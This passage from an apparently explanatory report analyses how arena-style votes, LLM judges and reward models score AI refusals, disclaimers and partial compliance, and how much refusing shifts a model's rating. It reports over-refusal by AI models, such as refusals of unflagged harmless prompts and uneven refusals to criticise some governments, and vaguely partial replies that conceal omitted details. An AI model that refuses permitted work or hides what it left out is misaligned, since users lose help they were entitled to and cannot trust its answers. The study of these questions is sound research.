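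The size of the penalty also depends on how it is measured. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare the answers in 10,000 English-language arena conversations from June to August 2024 on a list of traits. It gave each trait a "strength" between −1 and 1, calculated by multiplying how closely the trait matches visitors' choices beyond chance by the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. Refusing scored −0.05 and an avoidant tone −0.07, both among the five most discouraged traits, but conciseness scored −0.09. Conciseness can score lower than refusing even if visitors mind refusals more, because almost any two answers differ in length, while few pairs differ in whether the model declined. If only 5% of pairs differed in this way, the lowest possible score for refusing would be −0.05.

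The side-by-side format may also contribute to the penalty. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked at ordinary chats, where the user sees one answer and may complain or give praise in the next message. It reports that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one collection from the arena's website and under 1% in WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations. Refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise, and users mostly complained about poor answers. In a battle, by contrast, a visitor who might have accepted a refusal can see that another model answered the request.

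### Dangerous requests and harmless ones

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the prompts behind all 2,655 ethical refusals, and it did not flag 1,859 of them, or 70%. Pasch describes many of these unflagged prompts as ambiguous or low in stakes, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Some of the votes against ethical refusals therefore penalise over-refusal, which is useful feedback. This makes the low win rate less worrying than it would be if most of the refused requests had been dangerous.

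| Prompt behind the ethical refusal | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

About three-quarters of losses came on unflagged prompts. Some of these losses may have been undeserved, because the classifier also misses harmful requests. The 70% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of over-refusals, although some flagged prompts may have been harmless.

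Refusals lost less often on flagged prompts, and Pasch concludes that visitors accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. Another possible reason is that the other model is more likely to decline an obviously dangerous request as well, which produces more ties and fewer losses even if visitors' attitudes are the same. The flagged prompts do have more ties, and the comparison does not account for what the other model did. An ethical refusal of a flagged prompt still lost about four times as often as it won.

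The breakdown by type of content is less reliable. Refusals won 17% of the time on prompts flagged for hate, 15% on those flagged for illicit activity, 11% for harassment, and 5% for both sexual and violent content. The hate figure is based on only 41 prompts, or about seven wins. The win, loss and tie rates for sexual content (42 prompts) are identical to those for violence (234 prompts), and the rates for illicit activity and violent illicit activity also match each other. These two matches suggest a copying error in the table. The higher rate for illicit requests is plausible, since the reason for declining is easiest to see in these cases, but the figures are too unreliable to show whether voters resent refusals of violent fiction more than refusals of hate speech.

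Cautious answers do somewhat better when the competing answer contains harmful content. *EvalTree* (2025) used OpenAI's classifier to find battles in which one answer was toxic and the other was not, often because the second model had declined. Visitors preferred the toxic answer in 50.89% of these battles and the clean answer in 28.02%, with ties making up the other 21.09%. The clean answers' win rate is low, but much higher than the 4% for ethical refusals against normal answers in Pasch's data. Not all the clean answers were refusals, which accounts for some of the difference. Some visitors may also dislike toxic text once they see it, even if they asked for it.

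### Longer refusals and disclaimers

Win rates also varied with how a model declined. Ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much lengths typically vary) had a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Being closer in meaning to the prompt, which suggests a reply written for that request rather than a stock phrase, added 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, similarity added 2.5 points and length had no clear effect.

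Pasch advises developers to avoid formulaic refusals and to give reasons or alternatives. The evidence for this is indirect, because it uses length as a proxy for explanation. Across all replies in the dataset, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a gain of 7.9 points, nearly as large as the gain among ethical refusals. Voters may value the explanation in longer refusals, or they may favour longer text in general.

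Disclaimers do much better than refusals. Ethical disclaimers won 38% of their battles, slightly more than normal answers did, partly because a prompt that leads one model to add a warning often leads the other to refuse. Against normal answers, ethical disclaimers won 27% and technical ones 25%. With Pasch's controls, the win rate of ethical disclaimers was 7 points below that of normal answers, while that of ethical refusals was 37 points below.

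This result can be good or bad for safety. A model that answers a question about medication and adds a warning about doses has probably done the right thing. But if the café owner's model writes all ten fake reviews and notes at the top that misleading customers is wrong, the reply also counts as an ethical disclaimer, even though it is harmful compliance. The category covers any reply that helps and adds a disclaimer, whether or not the help was safe to give.

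### Language models as judges

In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) asked whether LLM judges mark down refusals as the visitors did. For each of the same battles, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B received the prompt and both answers, without the models' names, and picked a winner or called a tie.

| Judge | Kind of refusal | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
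|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | Ethical | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Ethical | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ethical | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
| Visitors | Technical | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | Technical | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | Technical | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won more than three times as often with either language model as judge as they did with visitors, partly because the language models rarely declared a tie. For normal answers, visitors declared a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3%. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with visitors, and more often with Llama. The last column, calculated from Pasch's rates, excludes ties. The gap remains large for ethical refusals and nearly disappears for technical ones, so tie rates don't fully explain the difference for ethical refusals.

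The regressions show the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points when visitors judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 29 and 20 points respectively. Visitors penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both language models did the reverse. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suspects that it comes from safety training, during which models learn to treat refusing as good behaviour. Pasch did not test this explanation and takes no position on whether the visitors or the language models judged better.

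Unlike GPT-4o, human voters may also have a use for the answers they judge, as the café owner did for the reviews. People judging answers to other visitors' prompts might be kinder to refusals, but Pasch's comparison has no such group. The setting also seems to affect how people judge. When Movva and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, they found that answers complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 points less often. So people do not always punish refusals, and an LLM judge that rewards them may resemble some human judges more than others.

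Replacing visitors with an LLM judge would therefore change how a ranking treats safety, even if the prompts and answers stayed the same. It would help models that decline dangerous requests, but also models that decline harmless ones, since 70% of the prompts behind these refusals were not flagged.

### Partial compliance and the asker's motive

Arena votes don't show why somebody made a request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, therefore assigned the motives themselves in an experiment. They wrote neutral-looking queries and gave each one a harmless and a malicious background story. In one case, the user asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive to a particular group.

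The 480 participants, all recruited in the United States through the survey platform Prolific, played these roles with four chatbots. Each rated eight replies, which makes 3,840 ratings of a query and its reply. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer related topic
- partial compliance
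- full compliance

Participants scored each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and frustration.

Of the five response styles, full compliance scored best, even when the participant was playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on every positive measure. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the reply matched what the participant expected, while the motive alone explained almost nothing.

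However, motive did matter in combination with the style of the reply. Participants playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing a harmless role did to over-refusals. If arena visitors behave in the same way, their votes give developers a perverse signal, because they react at least as badly to a justified refusal as to an unjustified one. But Zheng, Hu and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in role, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes may not react like someone who really wants them.

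The experiment also can't show that partial compliance would do well in an arena, because participants rated one reply at a time, whereas visitors to Arena compare two. Suppose one model gives the café owner general advice on what readers look for in a review, and the other writes ten reviews. The owner may find the advice more pleasant to read than a refusal and still vote for the reviews. The advantage of partial compliance would be clearest when the other model refuses outright, which would fit the high overall win rate of Pasch's disclaimers.

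The partially compliant replies that participants liked were, by definition, deliberately vague and did not say that anything had been left out. Participants may have liked them partly because they did not notice the omissions. Replies that said which details were missing would be more honest, but they might get lower ratings.

Models seldom comply partially by default. *Let Them Down Easy!* also examined nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance least of all response styles when the prompt included a malicious motive. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. However, the two papers define partial compliance differently. Li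 and colleagues counted a reply as partial only if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user had asked for, so general advice on the topic could count as a refusal with an alternative.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues also scored the five styles with six automatic evaluators. Five were reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and the sixth was GPT-4o as a judge. Each evaluator scored the replies with no stated motive, a harmless motive and a malicious motive. The test covered the neutral-looking queries and 440 queries from CASE-Bench, a safety dataset whose queries look harmful.

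Most of the reward models responded strongly to motive, unlike the participants. For neutral-looking queries, a malicious motive shifted their preference from full and partial compliance to direct and explained refusals. For harmful-looking queries, the models disagreed. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also report that partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring alternative to full compliance in all conditions. That is hard to reconcile with its good scores on neutral-looking queries, so the safest conclusion is that reward models undervalue partial compliance when a request seems dangerous. The participants liked partial compliance best of the four refusal styles, whatever role they played.

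### Do the old rates still hold?

Developers have since replaced the models in Pasch's battles, and the visitors may have changed too. Chen and colleagues provide evidence about the visitors in their study of why "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose between May 2023 and August 2024.

Chen and colleagues tested whether harder prompts explained the rise. Controlling for language, subject and difficulty reduced it only from 1.71 to 1.63 percentage points a month. The share also rose among individual voters, by 1.90 points a month for those who could be followed for at least a month using a code derived from their network address. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. The researchers conclude that visitors had come to expect more as AI systems in general improved.

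Refusals did not cause the trend, which was still 1.60 points a month excluding battles marked as containing a refusal. But rising standards can change the results for refusals. In the model that Chen and colleagues propose, a visitor perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b and has a minimum standard r. The visitor votes "both are bad" if neither answer meets that standard, meaning max(q_a, q_b) < r, and otherwise votes for the better answer.

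Suppose the café owner rates a refusal at 1 and a set of clumsy reviews at 5. If the owner's standard is 4, the reviews win and the refusal loses. If the standard is 6, the owner votes "both are bad", so the refusal avoids a loss even though the owner likes it no better. If standards kept rising after 2024, refusals today might lose less often than Pasch's 51% and tie more often than 41%, with hardly any more wins. Because Arena counts a tie as half a win, refusing would then lower a model's rating a little less. But models have also improved, which makes an opponent's answer more likely to meet the higher standard and beat the refusal.

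The stronger model's steady share of decisive votes in 2024 is weak evidence of how visitors judged refusals. If about 5% of battles include a refusal, a 10-point shift in how visitors vote on those battles would move the overall share by only half a point, which is within the ±1.9-point margin of error for the change over that period.

Refusals may have changed less than the models. Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models still justify refusals mainly on ethical grounds, the type that did worst in Pasch's data, with explicit wording that often presents the request as wrong. But the models also often offered or supplied a safer alternative, which may make refusals more welcome than the short apologies common in 2023. These results come from a test set of harmful prompts, so they don't show how often the same models decline harmless requests in an arena.

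Refusals probably still lose most battles against an answer that helps, but the rates of 8% and 4% come from an earlier generation of models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses two public releases of newer votes that would allow a fresh estimate, one from June to August 2024 and one from April to July 2025. Both releases include the prompts, the two answers and the votes. Pasch has published the refusal classifier, so another researcher could apply it to these releases after checking by hand that it still detects newer models' refusals.

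## How far refusals can move a rating

Visitors seldom vote for refusals, but refusals are also rare. Ethical refusals made up 2.66% of replies in Pasch's battles. The effect on a model's rating can be calculated from how often the model refuses and how often those refusals win votes.

### Two otherwise equal models

Suppose two models handle ordinary requests equally well, so each wins half of those battles. They differ only on a share q of prompts, such as the café owner's request for invented reviews, where the first model declines and the second answers. If the first model wins a share w of these battles, its overall win rate is

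p = (1 − q) / 2 + q × w

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this win rate into a rating gap:

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Pasch found that ethical refusals won 8% of their battles and lost 51%. Leaving out ties, their win rate w is 0.08 / 0.59, or about 0.136. If two models are otherwise evenly matched and the first declines 2.66% of prompts, its overall win rate p is 0.490 and its rating is about 7 points lower than the other's.

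| Share of prompts declined (q) | Ties left out (w = 0.136) | Ties as half a win (w = 0.285) | Refusals always lose (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 2.66% | −6.7 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| 10% | −25.4 | −14.9 | −34.9 |

For small values of q, the gap is close to −695 × q × (0.5 − w). Each percentage point of prompts that a model declines therefore lowers its rating by about 2.5 points if ties are left out and 1.5 points if a tie counts as half a win.

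The 2.66% is an average over all the models in the data, some of which probably declined far more often than others. Refusals put a model behind only if it declines prompts that other models answer.

The 8% win rate also includes battles in which both models refused, but in the example the other model always answers. Ethical refusals won only 4% of battles against normal answers. If they lost the other 96%, declining 2.66% of prompts would create a gap of 8.5 points. The last column of the table shows that, between two otherwise equal models, declining 2.66% of prompts can't create a gap of more than about 9 points, however much visitors dislike refusals.

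### How much ties matter

Arena's published scores count a tie as half a win. Since 41% of ethical refusals tied, counting ties this way raises w from 0.136 to 0.285 and shrinks the rating gap at 2.66% from 7 points to 4.

Leaving out ties also reduces the weight of refusals, because ethical refusals tied more often than normal answers did (41% against 31%). They make up about 2.3% of the decisive votes instead of 2.66%, which lowers the gap without ties from about 7 points to about 6.

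Part of the remaining difference between 4 and 6 points comes from a change of scale. Arena also publishes a text ranking without ties, in which the scores are further apart. In mid-November 2026, the leading model was 249 points ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B in the main ranking and 356 points ahead in the one without ties, a gap about 1.4 times as large. Among the top 50 models, the scale stretched by a factor of about 1.3. Four points in the main ranking therefore correspond to between 5 and 6 in the other. Relative to the distances between models, refusing lowers a rating by nearly the same amount under either method.

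The base of the rating scale matters more, and published accounts differ on which base is used. The table uses base 10. In base e, every gap in the table would be 2.3 times as large, so the 4 points would become 9.

Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if a tie means the two models are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of arena battles, the largest with 106,000 battles between 55 text models. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating them. In one version they skipped the update after a tie but still predicted ties.

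Skipping these updates made the predictions more accurate with all four rating systems tested, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms (1.1% for Bradley–Terry). On battles between models that can search the web, accuracy with Bradley–Terry rose from 46.28% to 47.29%, a relative gain of 2.2%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help, so the gain did not come just from using fewer votes.

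Tang and colleagues then looked for what makes a tie more likely. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

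These results suggest that a tie often reflects the prompt more than the models' relative ability. Tang and colleagues did not analyse refusals separately, but the same explanation fits battles in which both models decline, or in which the visitor rejects both a refusal and a poor answer. In either case Arena gives the refusal half a win, even though the visitor has not indicated that they liked it. The 4-point figure is therefore the better estimate of the effect on the published rating, while the decisive votes are better evidence of which answer visitors prefer. However, the prediction gains are small, and Tang and colleagues updated the ratings after every battle, whereas Arena fits all the votes together. Their study is a reason to be cautious about ties, but it does not settle how Arena should count them.

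### Voters set the direction, prompts set the size

Refusing raises a model's rating if refusals win more than half of their battles and lowers it if they win less than half, so the direction of the change depends only on w. The size of the change also depends on q, which can only be large if visitors often send prompts that one model declines and another answers.

A small q limits the penalty for refusing, but it limits any penalty for harmful compliance just as much. Suppose an arena's visitors prefer the refusal in 80% of battles on dangerous requests. If these requests make up 0.5% of prompts, a model that always complies falls about 1 point behind one that always declines. If visitors prefer the refusal every time, the gap is 1.7 points. A small improvement in programming answers, which about 30% of the prompts call for, could easily make up for that.

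The possible penalty for dangerous answers about self-harm is even smaller. Self-harm came up in 0.09% of the conversations that Zheng and colleagues published. If the same share of battles involved it, a model that lost all of them would drop by about 0.3 points, too little to notice in a ranking that shows whole numbers.

Flagged prompts made up 3% of requests in the arena's early data, so even all of them together have a limited effect on ratings. If one model complied with all of them, the other declined all of them, and every visitor preferred the refusal, the rating gap would be about 10 points. That would be enough to change a model's place near the top, but visitors don't come close to agreeing that much in any arena data.

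Harmful compliance changes a model's rank only slightly, whether visitors reward or punish it. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that the model handles dangerous requests well.

### Where the penalty comes from

The same calculation can separate the penalty for declining prompts that a moderation classifier flags from the penalty for declining other prompts. If ties count as half a win, each type of refusal falls short of an even result by half the difference between its loss rate and its win rate. Multiplying this shortfall by that type's share of all replies, and by 695, gives the rating points lost.

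| Prompt behind the refusal | Share of all replies | Shortfall per refusal | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.80% | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Not flagged | 1.86% | 0.24 | 3.1 |

Refusals of unflagged prompts account for about three-quarters of the penalty (78% counting ties as half a win, 75% excluding ties). They are more than twice as common as refusals of flagged prompts, and each carries a larger penalty on average.

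This makes the incentive less alarming than the 4-point total might suggest. A developer could recover about 3 points by training a model to answer the unflagged prompts as well as its rivals do, without complying with any flagged requests. Much of that gain would come from reducing over-refusal, but probably not all of it, because the classifier also misses harmful requests.

But the remaining point is still a reward for compliance. Visitors penalise refusals of flagged prompts two-thirds as heavily as refusals of unflagged ones, so a dangerous-looking request reduces the penalty but does not remove it. A developer who reduced refusals indiscriminately would gain all 4 points, and the rating alone would not show how many came from harmful compliance.

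### Four points near the top

A few points can move a model several places near the top of the ranking, though in the middle they rarely change how anyone sees it. On 22 November 2026, the models from fifth to fifteenth place in Arena's text ranking were within 14 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.7, at its high setting, was tenth with 1,501 points. Four more points would have put it sixth, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,504.

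If the fifth-placed model, with 1,507 points, began to decline 10% of prompts that its rivals answered, it would lose about 15 points and fall to about fifteenth place. Refusals are unlikely to explain more than a point or two of the gap between models that decline at similar rates.

A 4-point penalty is also about the size of the margins of error in the mid-November Arena ranking, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance in any one of the scores below. The leader had 1,526 points with a margin of ±10, based on 4,273 votes. The second model had 1,522 ± 5, and the fifth had 1,504 ± 4, based on 45,469 votes. The tenth model had 1,497 ± 5, with a rank spread of 4 to 21.

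More votes narrow a rating's margin of error, but the refusal penalty stays the same as long as visitors keep sending the same kinds of prompts and preferring the same kinds of answers. One model in the mid-November ranking had 153,897 votes and a margin of ±2. If two models had margins that narrow, a gap of just over 4 points would separate their intervals. Arena would then show a reliable difference between them, even if it came entirely from their refusals.

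Small movements at the top are also common. Between 18 and 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in Arena's ranking grew from 5 points to 7, while Arena added about 50,000 votes across all models. A developer who saw a new version gain 2 points could not tell from the ranking whether the gain came from a better model, fewer refusals or chance.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

The order of two closely matched models can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 57,477 early Chatbot Arena battles, the same number as in the dataset from which Pasch selected the single-prompt battles. They estimated how much removing each vote would change the difference between two models' scores, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to check the result.

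Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls a Bradley–Terry rating with a weight equal to the difference between the actual result and the expected one. A loss to an opponent that the model is expected to beat 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

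A strong model therefore loses more rating points by refusing than the example of two equal models suggests. Suppose its opponents are all 100 points weaker, so that it normally wins 64% of its battles, and that visitors vote on its refusals as they do on any other model's. If ties count as half a win, declining 2.66% of prompts then lowers its rating by about 7 points instead of 4. The drop is larger because the strong model would probably have won the battles it gives up, whereas a weaker model would often have lost them anyway.

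Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in other arenas, though seldom to the same degree. Changing the top model took 28 of 29,845 votes in an arena for questions about images and 61 of 24,469 in one for web search. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions and judges explains the difference. But MT-bench compares only six models, and the gaps between their scores also affect how easily the order can change.

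Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied reversed votes as well as removed ones. In the dataset of 57,477 battles, reversing three votes changed the top model. Their method needed five removals to do the same, compared with two for Huang and colleagues, so the minimum found depends on the method. Across their datasets, making one model overtake another by more than the margins of error took on average 13 times as many changes.

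Both studies searched for the most damaging votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random instead, the overall order barely moved, so a few scattered refusals would usually make no difference. But refusals affect many battles, and most of the decisive votes in them go against the model that refused. In the mid-November ranking, the leader had 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead, which equalled about 25 wins against equal opponents. If it had declined 2.66% of the prompts in those battles, it would have refused 114 times and, at Pasch's rates, lost about 25 wins.

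## Contested and specialist questions

Most answers in an arena are neither refusals nor harmful compliance, but votes can be a weak guide to their quality too. Voters may disagree about values, so the same answer wins or loses depending on who asked. They may also not know enough to notice an error, so a confident but wrong answer can beat a careful one.

### Votes on political disputes

Contested prompts are questions on which reasonable people disagree because their politics, culture or morals differ. Jung and colleagues also examined the replies to the 1,158 prompts in their data that concerned political or historical disputes. Three language models labelled each of the 2,316 replies as either taking a side or presenting several viewpoints, and each reply received the majority label.

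Only 139 replies (6%) took a side, and 22 (1%) were refusals. One-sided replies were most common when the visitor asked for a verdict, as in "Which country is right: Israel or Palestine?" Most refusals were responses to prompts about Chinese politics or history, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan.

People do not always agree on what counts as taking a side. Three human labellers checked 278 of the replies, and their agreement was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between their majority label and the language models' majority label was higher, at 0.73.

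Visitors picked a winner in 81 battles between a reply that took a side and one that didn't. The one-sided reply won 44 of them (54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%). On the rating scale, that interval runs from a 42-point disadvantage for taking a side to a 108-point advantage. Jung and colleagues had expected balanced replies to do better, but the result shows no clear preference either way. If visitors had no preference, one-sided replies would do at least this well about a quarter of the time (p = 0.25).

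An even split could also come from strong, opposing views. If half the visitors reward a reply that supports Taiwan's independence and the other half punish it, the reply wins half its battles, just as it would if nobody cared. The votes don't include the voter's politics, so we can't distinguish the two cases with these data.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 16 places lower on this slice (a subset of prompts with its own ranking) than it did overall. It also took sides more often than any other model, in about 30% of its replies. Taking sides may not explain the drop, since one-sided replies in general won slightly more than half of their decided battles. Chance may explain much of it, because the 53 models in the data average only about 44 replies each on this slice. Voters may also have disliked the particular sides Kimi K2 took, or something unrelated to politics.

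Contested questions are so rare among the prompts that a model would gain less than one point in the overall ranking by taking a side on all of them and winning 65% of those battles.

### A study that sought out disagreement

Arena visitors send too few prompts on contested topics to show how people judge the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately collected such prompts for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something people in their community would disagree about.

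The instructions worked as intended. Controversial conversations were often about abortion, gender identity or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while the free ones tended to be about recipes, travel and popular culture. The sample was more varied than most, though it leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone wrote in English.

Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues converted these ratings into pairwise wins and ranked the models with a method related to Google's PageRank. A model's score is the share of time that a random walk between models would spend on it over many steps. At each step, the walk draws a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model.

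The PRISM paper applied the same method to Chatbot Arena's battles, using the 14 models in both datasets and the same number of battles for each pair. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the arena, and some open models, such as the small Zephyr-7B, did significantly better.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the prompts (controversies and culture instead of tasks and code), the more varied participants, or the incentives of paid work. The comparison can't separate these explanations. PRISM also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which may have removed an advantage that stronger models get from long, detailed answers.

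A comparison within PRISM gives better evidence about the effect of prompts, because the same participants took part in each type of conversation. Zephyr-7B ranked high in controversial conversations but not in free ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings also varied with the participants' region. Mistral-7B, another open model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

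Claude 2's caution may have contributed to its lower rank on controversial topics. When one participant asked whether trans women should compete professionally against other women, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 both replied that they had no definitive view and that several sides had reasonable arguments. The participant rated these replies 6 and 5 out of 100. When another participant asked how to get someone to like them romantically, both models declined to give advice about manipulating or deceiving people, and both replies scored 6. The second case is clearly an over-refusal, but the first is harder to classify, since many people would want a model not to take sides on that question.

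### The penalty for declining in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues ran a regression on about 30,000 replies to find out what affected their ratings. Replies that contained a refusal scored 9 points lower out of 100 than those that didn't, about the same drop as for a reply 330 characters shorter. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered the score by a further 2.3 points. All the features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the regression did not adjust for the topic or the participant.

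At least one model refused in 9% of the conversations, and in 73% of those the participant chose a model that had not refused. This is compatible with a mild penalty for refusing, or even none. A participant picking at random from four models would choose a non-refusing one 75% of the time if one had refused, and 50% of the time if two had.

In Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, by contrast, ethical refusals won only 4% of their battles against normal answers. The two studies' different definitions of a refusal may explain part of the gap. PRISM's list of refusal phrases includes statements that the model holds no personal opinions, so a reply that explained the debate but gave no verdict could count as a refusal. Participants may find such a reply acceptable on contested questions. The 50-word limit may also have helped refusals by making the competing answers less useful.

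### Refusals to criticise governments

Some patterns of refusal appear only across many prompts, so they would be almost invisible in an arena. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) found one such pattern. The Board, an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, sent ten models from six companies requests about leaders and institutions in ten places.

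Of these ten places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board asked for protest flyers, satirical limericks, yes-or-no opinions, and content that depicted or justified violence. It repeated each request five times in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 replies.

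For flyers and non-violent limericks, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
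| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It declined all five against Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not do this for "any other political leader" either. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable accounts of why a model refused. The test can't show whether the pattern comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

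Whether these are over-refusals is contested. The Board regards political criticism as protected by human rights law, and the person asking was not in any of the countries concerned. But someone in Thailand who hands out a flyer against the king risks prosecution, and a flyer requested elsewhere could end up there. This risk would justify a warning more easily than a refusal, especially when the same model helps with flyers against other leaders.

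An arena would have trouble detecting that a model refuses to criticise some governments but not others. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asked for criticism of a restrictive government, which is probably an overestimate. If Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of these prompts and lost every resulting battle, its rating would fall by about 0.2 points. Each visitor would also see only one refusal, so someone who was refused a flyer criticising one leader could not know that the same model would have written it about another.

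The prompt mix would also affect which model looked more restrictive. If visitors asked only about the five permissive places, Llama 4 Maverick would never refuse, while GPT-5.2 would refuse nearly a quarter of the time. Llama would refuse more often than GPT-5.2 if they asked only about the restrictive places. An arena would therefore favour Llama as long as most visitors wanted satire about American or British politicians, even though GPT-5.2 treats the two groups almost equally.

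The 1% refusal rate that Jung and colleagues found on political disputes is consistent with the Board's results, because visitors to the arena mostly asked about disputes, while the Board asked for material to use in them. The Board also defined refusal more broadly. The models refused 41% of its opinion requests in both groups of places, but that figure counts balanced replies that gave no yes or no, many of which Jung and colleagues would have classed as presenting several viewpoints.

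Refusals were also rare in a test that asked models only to repeat text. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues to several OpenAI and DeepSeek systems and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9%. They repeated the test every two weeks and saw changes that the companies had not announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing more content about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September. Arena fits a model's old and new votes together, so a change like this would be hard to see in its scores even if visitors often asked about these subjects.

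### Voters and correct answers in mathematics

Contested questions may have no correct answer, but mathematical questions do, which allows a direct check of whether voters prefer the correct answer. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash grade both replies to each of 2,773 arena prompts with a definite mathematical answer. They kept the 2,143 battles on which the two graders agreed.

In 23% of these battles, or about 490, one reply was correct and the other wrong. Visitors chose the correct one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. They tended to choose the wrong one when the problem involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes or square roots.

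A win rate of 74% corresponds to a lead of about 182 points, so correctness clearly matters to voters. But mathematics problems are a favourable test, because many visitors who send one may already know the answer and others can check it with a calculator. The study also left out about 630 battles in which the graders disagreed. If those problems were harder, visitors probably did worse on them.

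Both replies were correct in 67% of the battles, and visitors still picked a winner in 56% of those. About 800 wins were therefore between two correct replies, compared with about 365 in which a correct reply beat a wrong one. A mathematics ranking based on these votes therefore depends heavily on qualities other than correctness. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a clear explanation is better than a confusing one. A model can also rank high on both votes and accuracy, as MiniMax-M1 did in mathematics, where it came first by votes and fourth by accuracy.

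### When the voter cannot see the error

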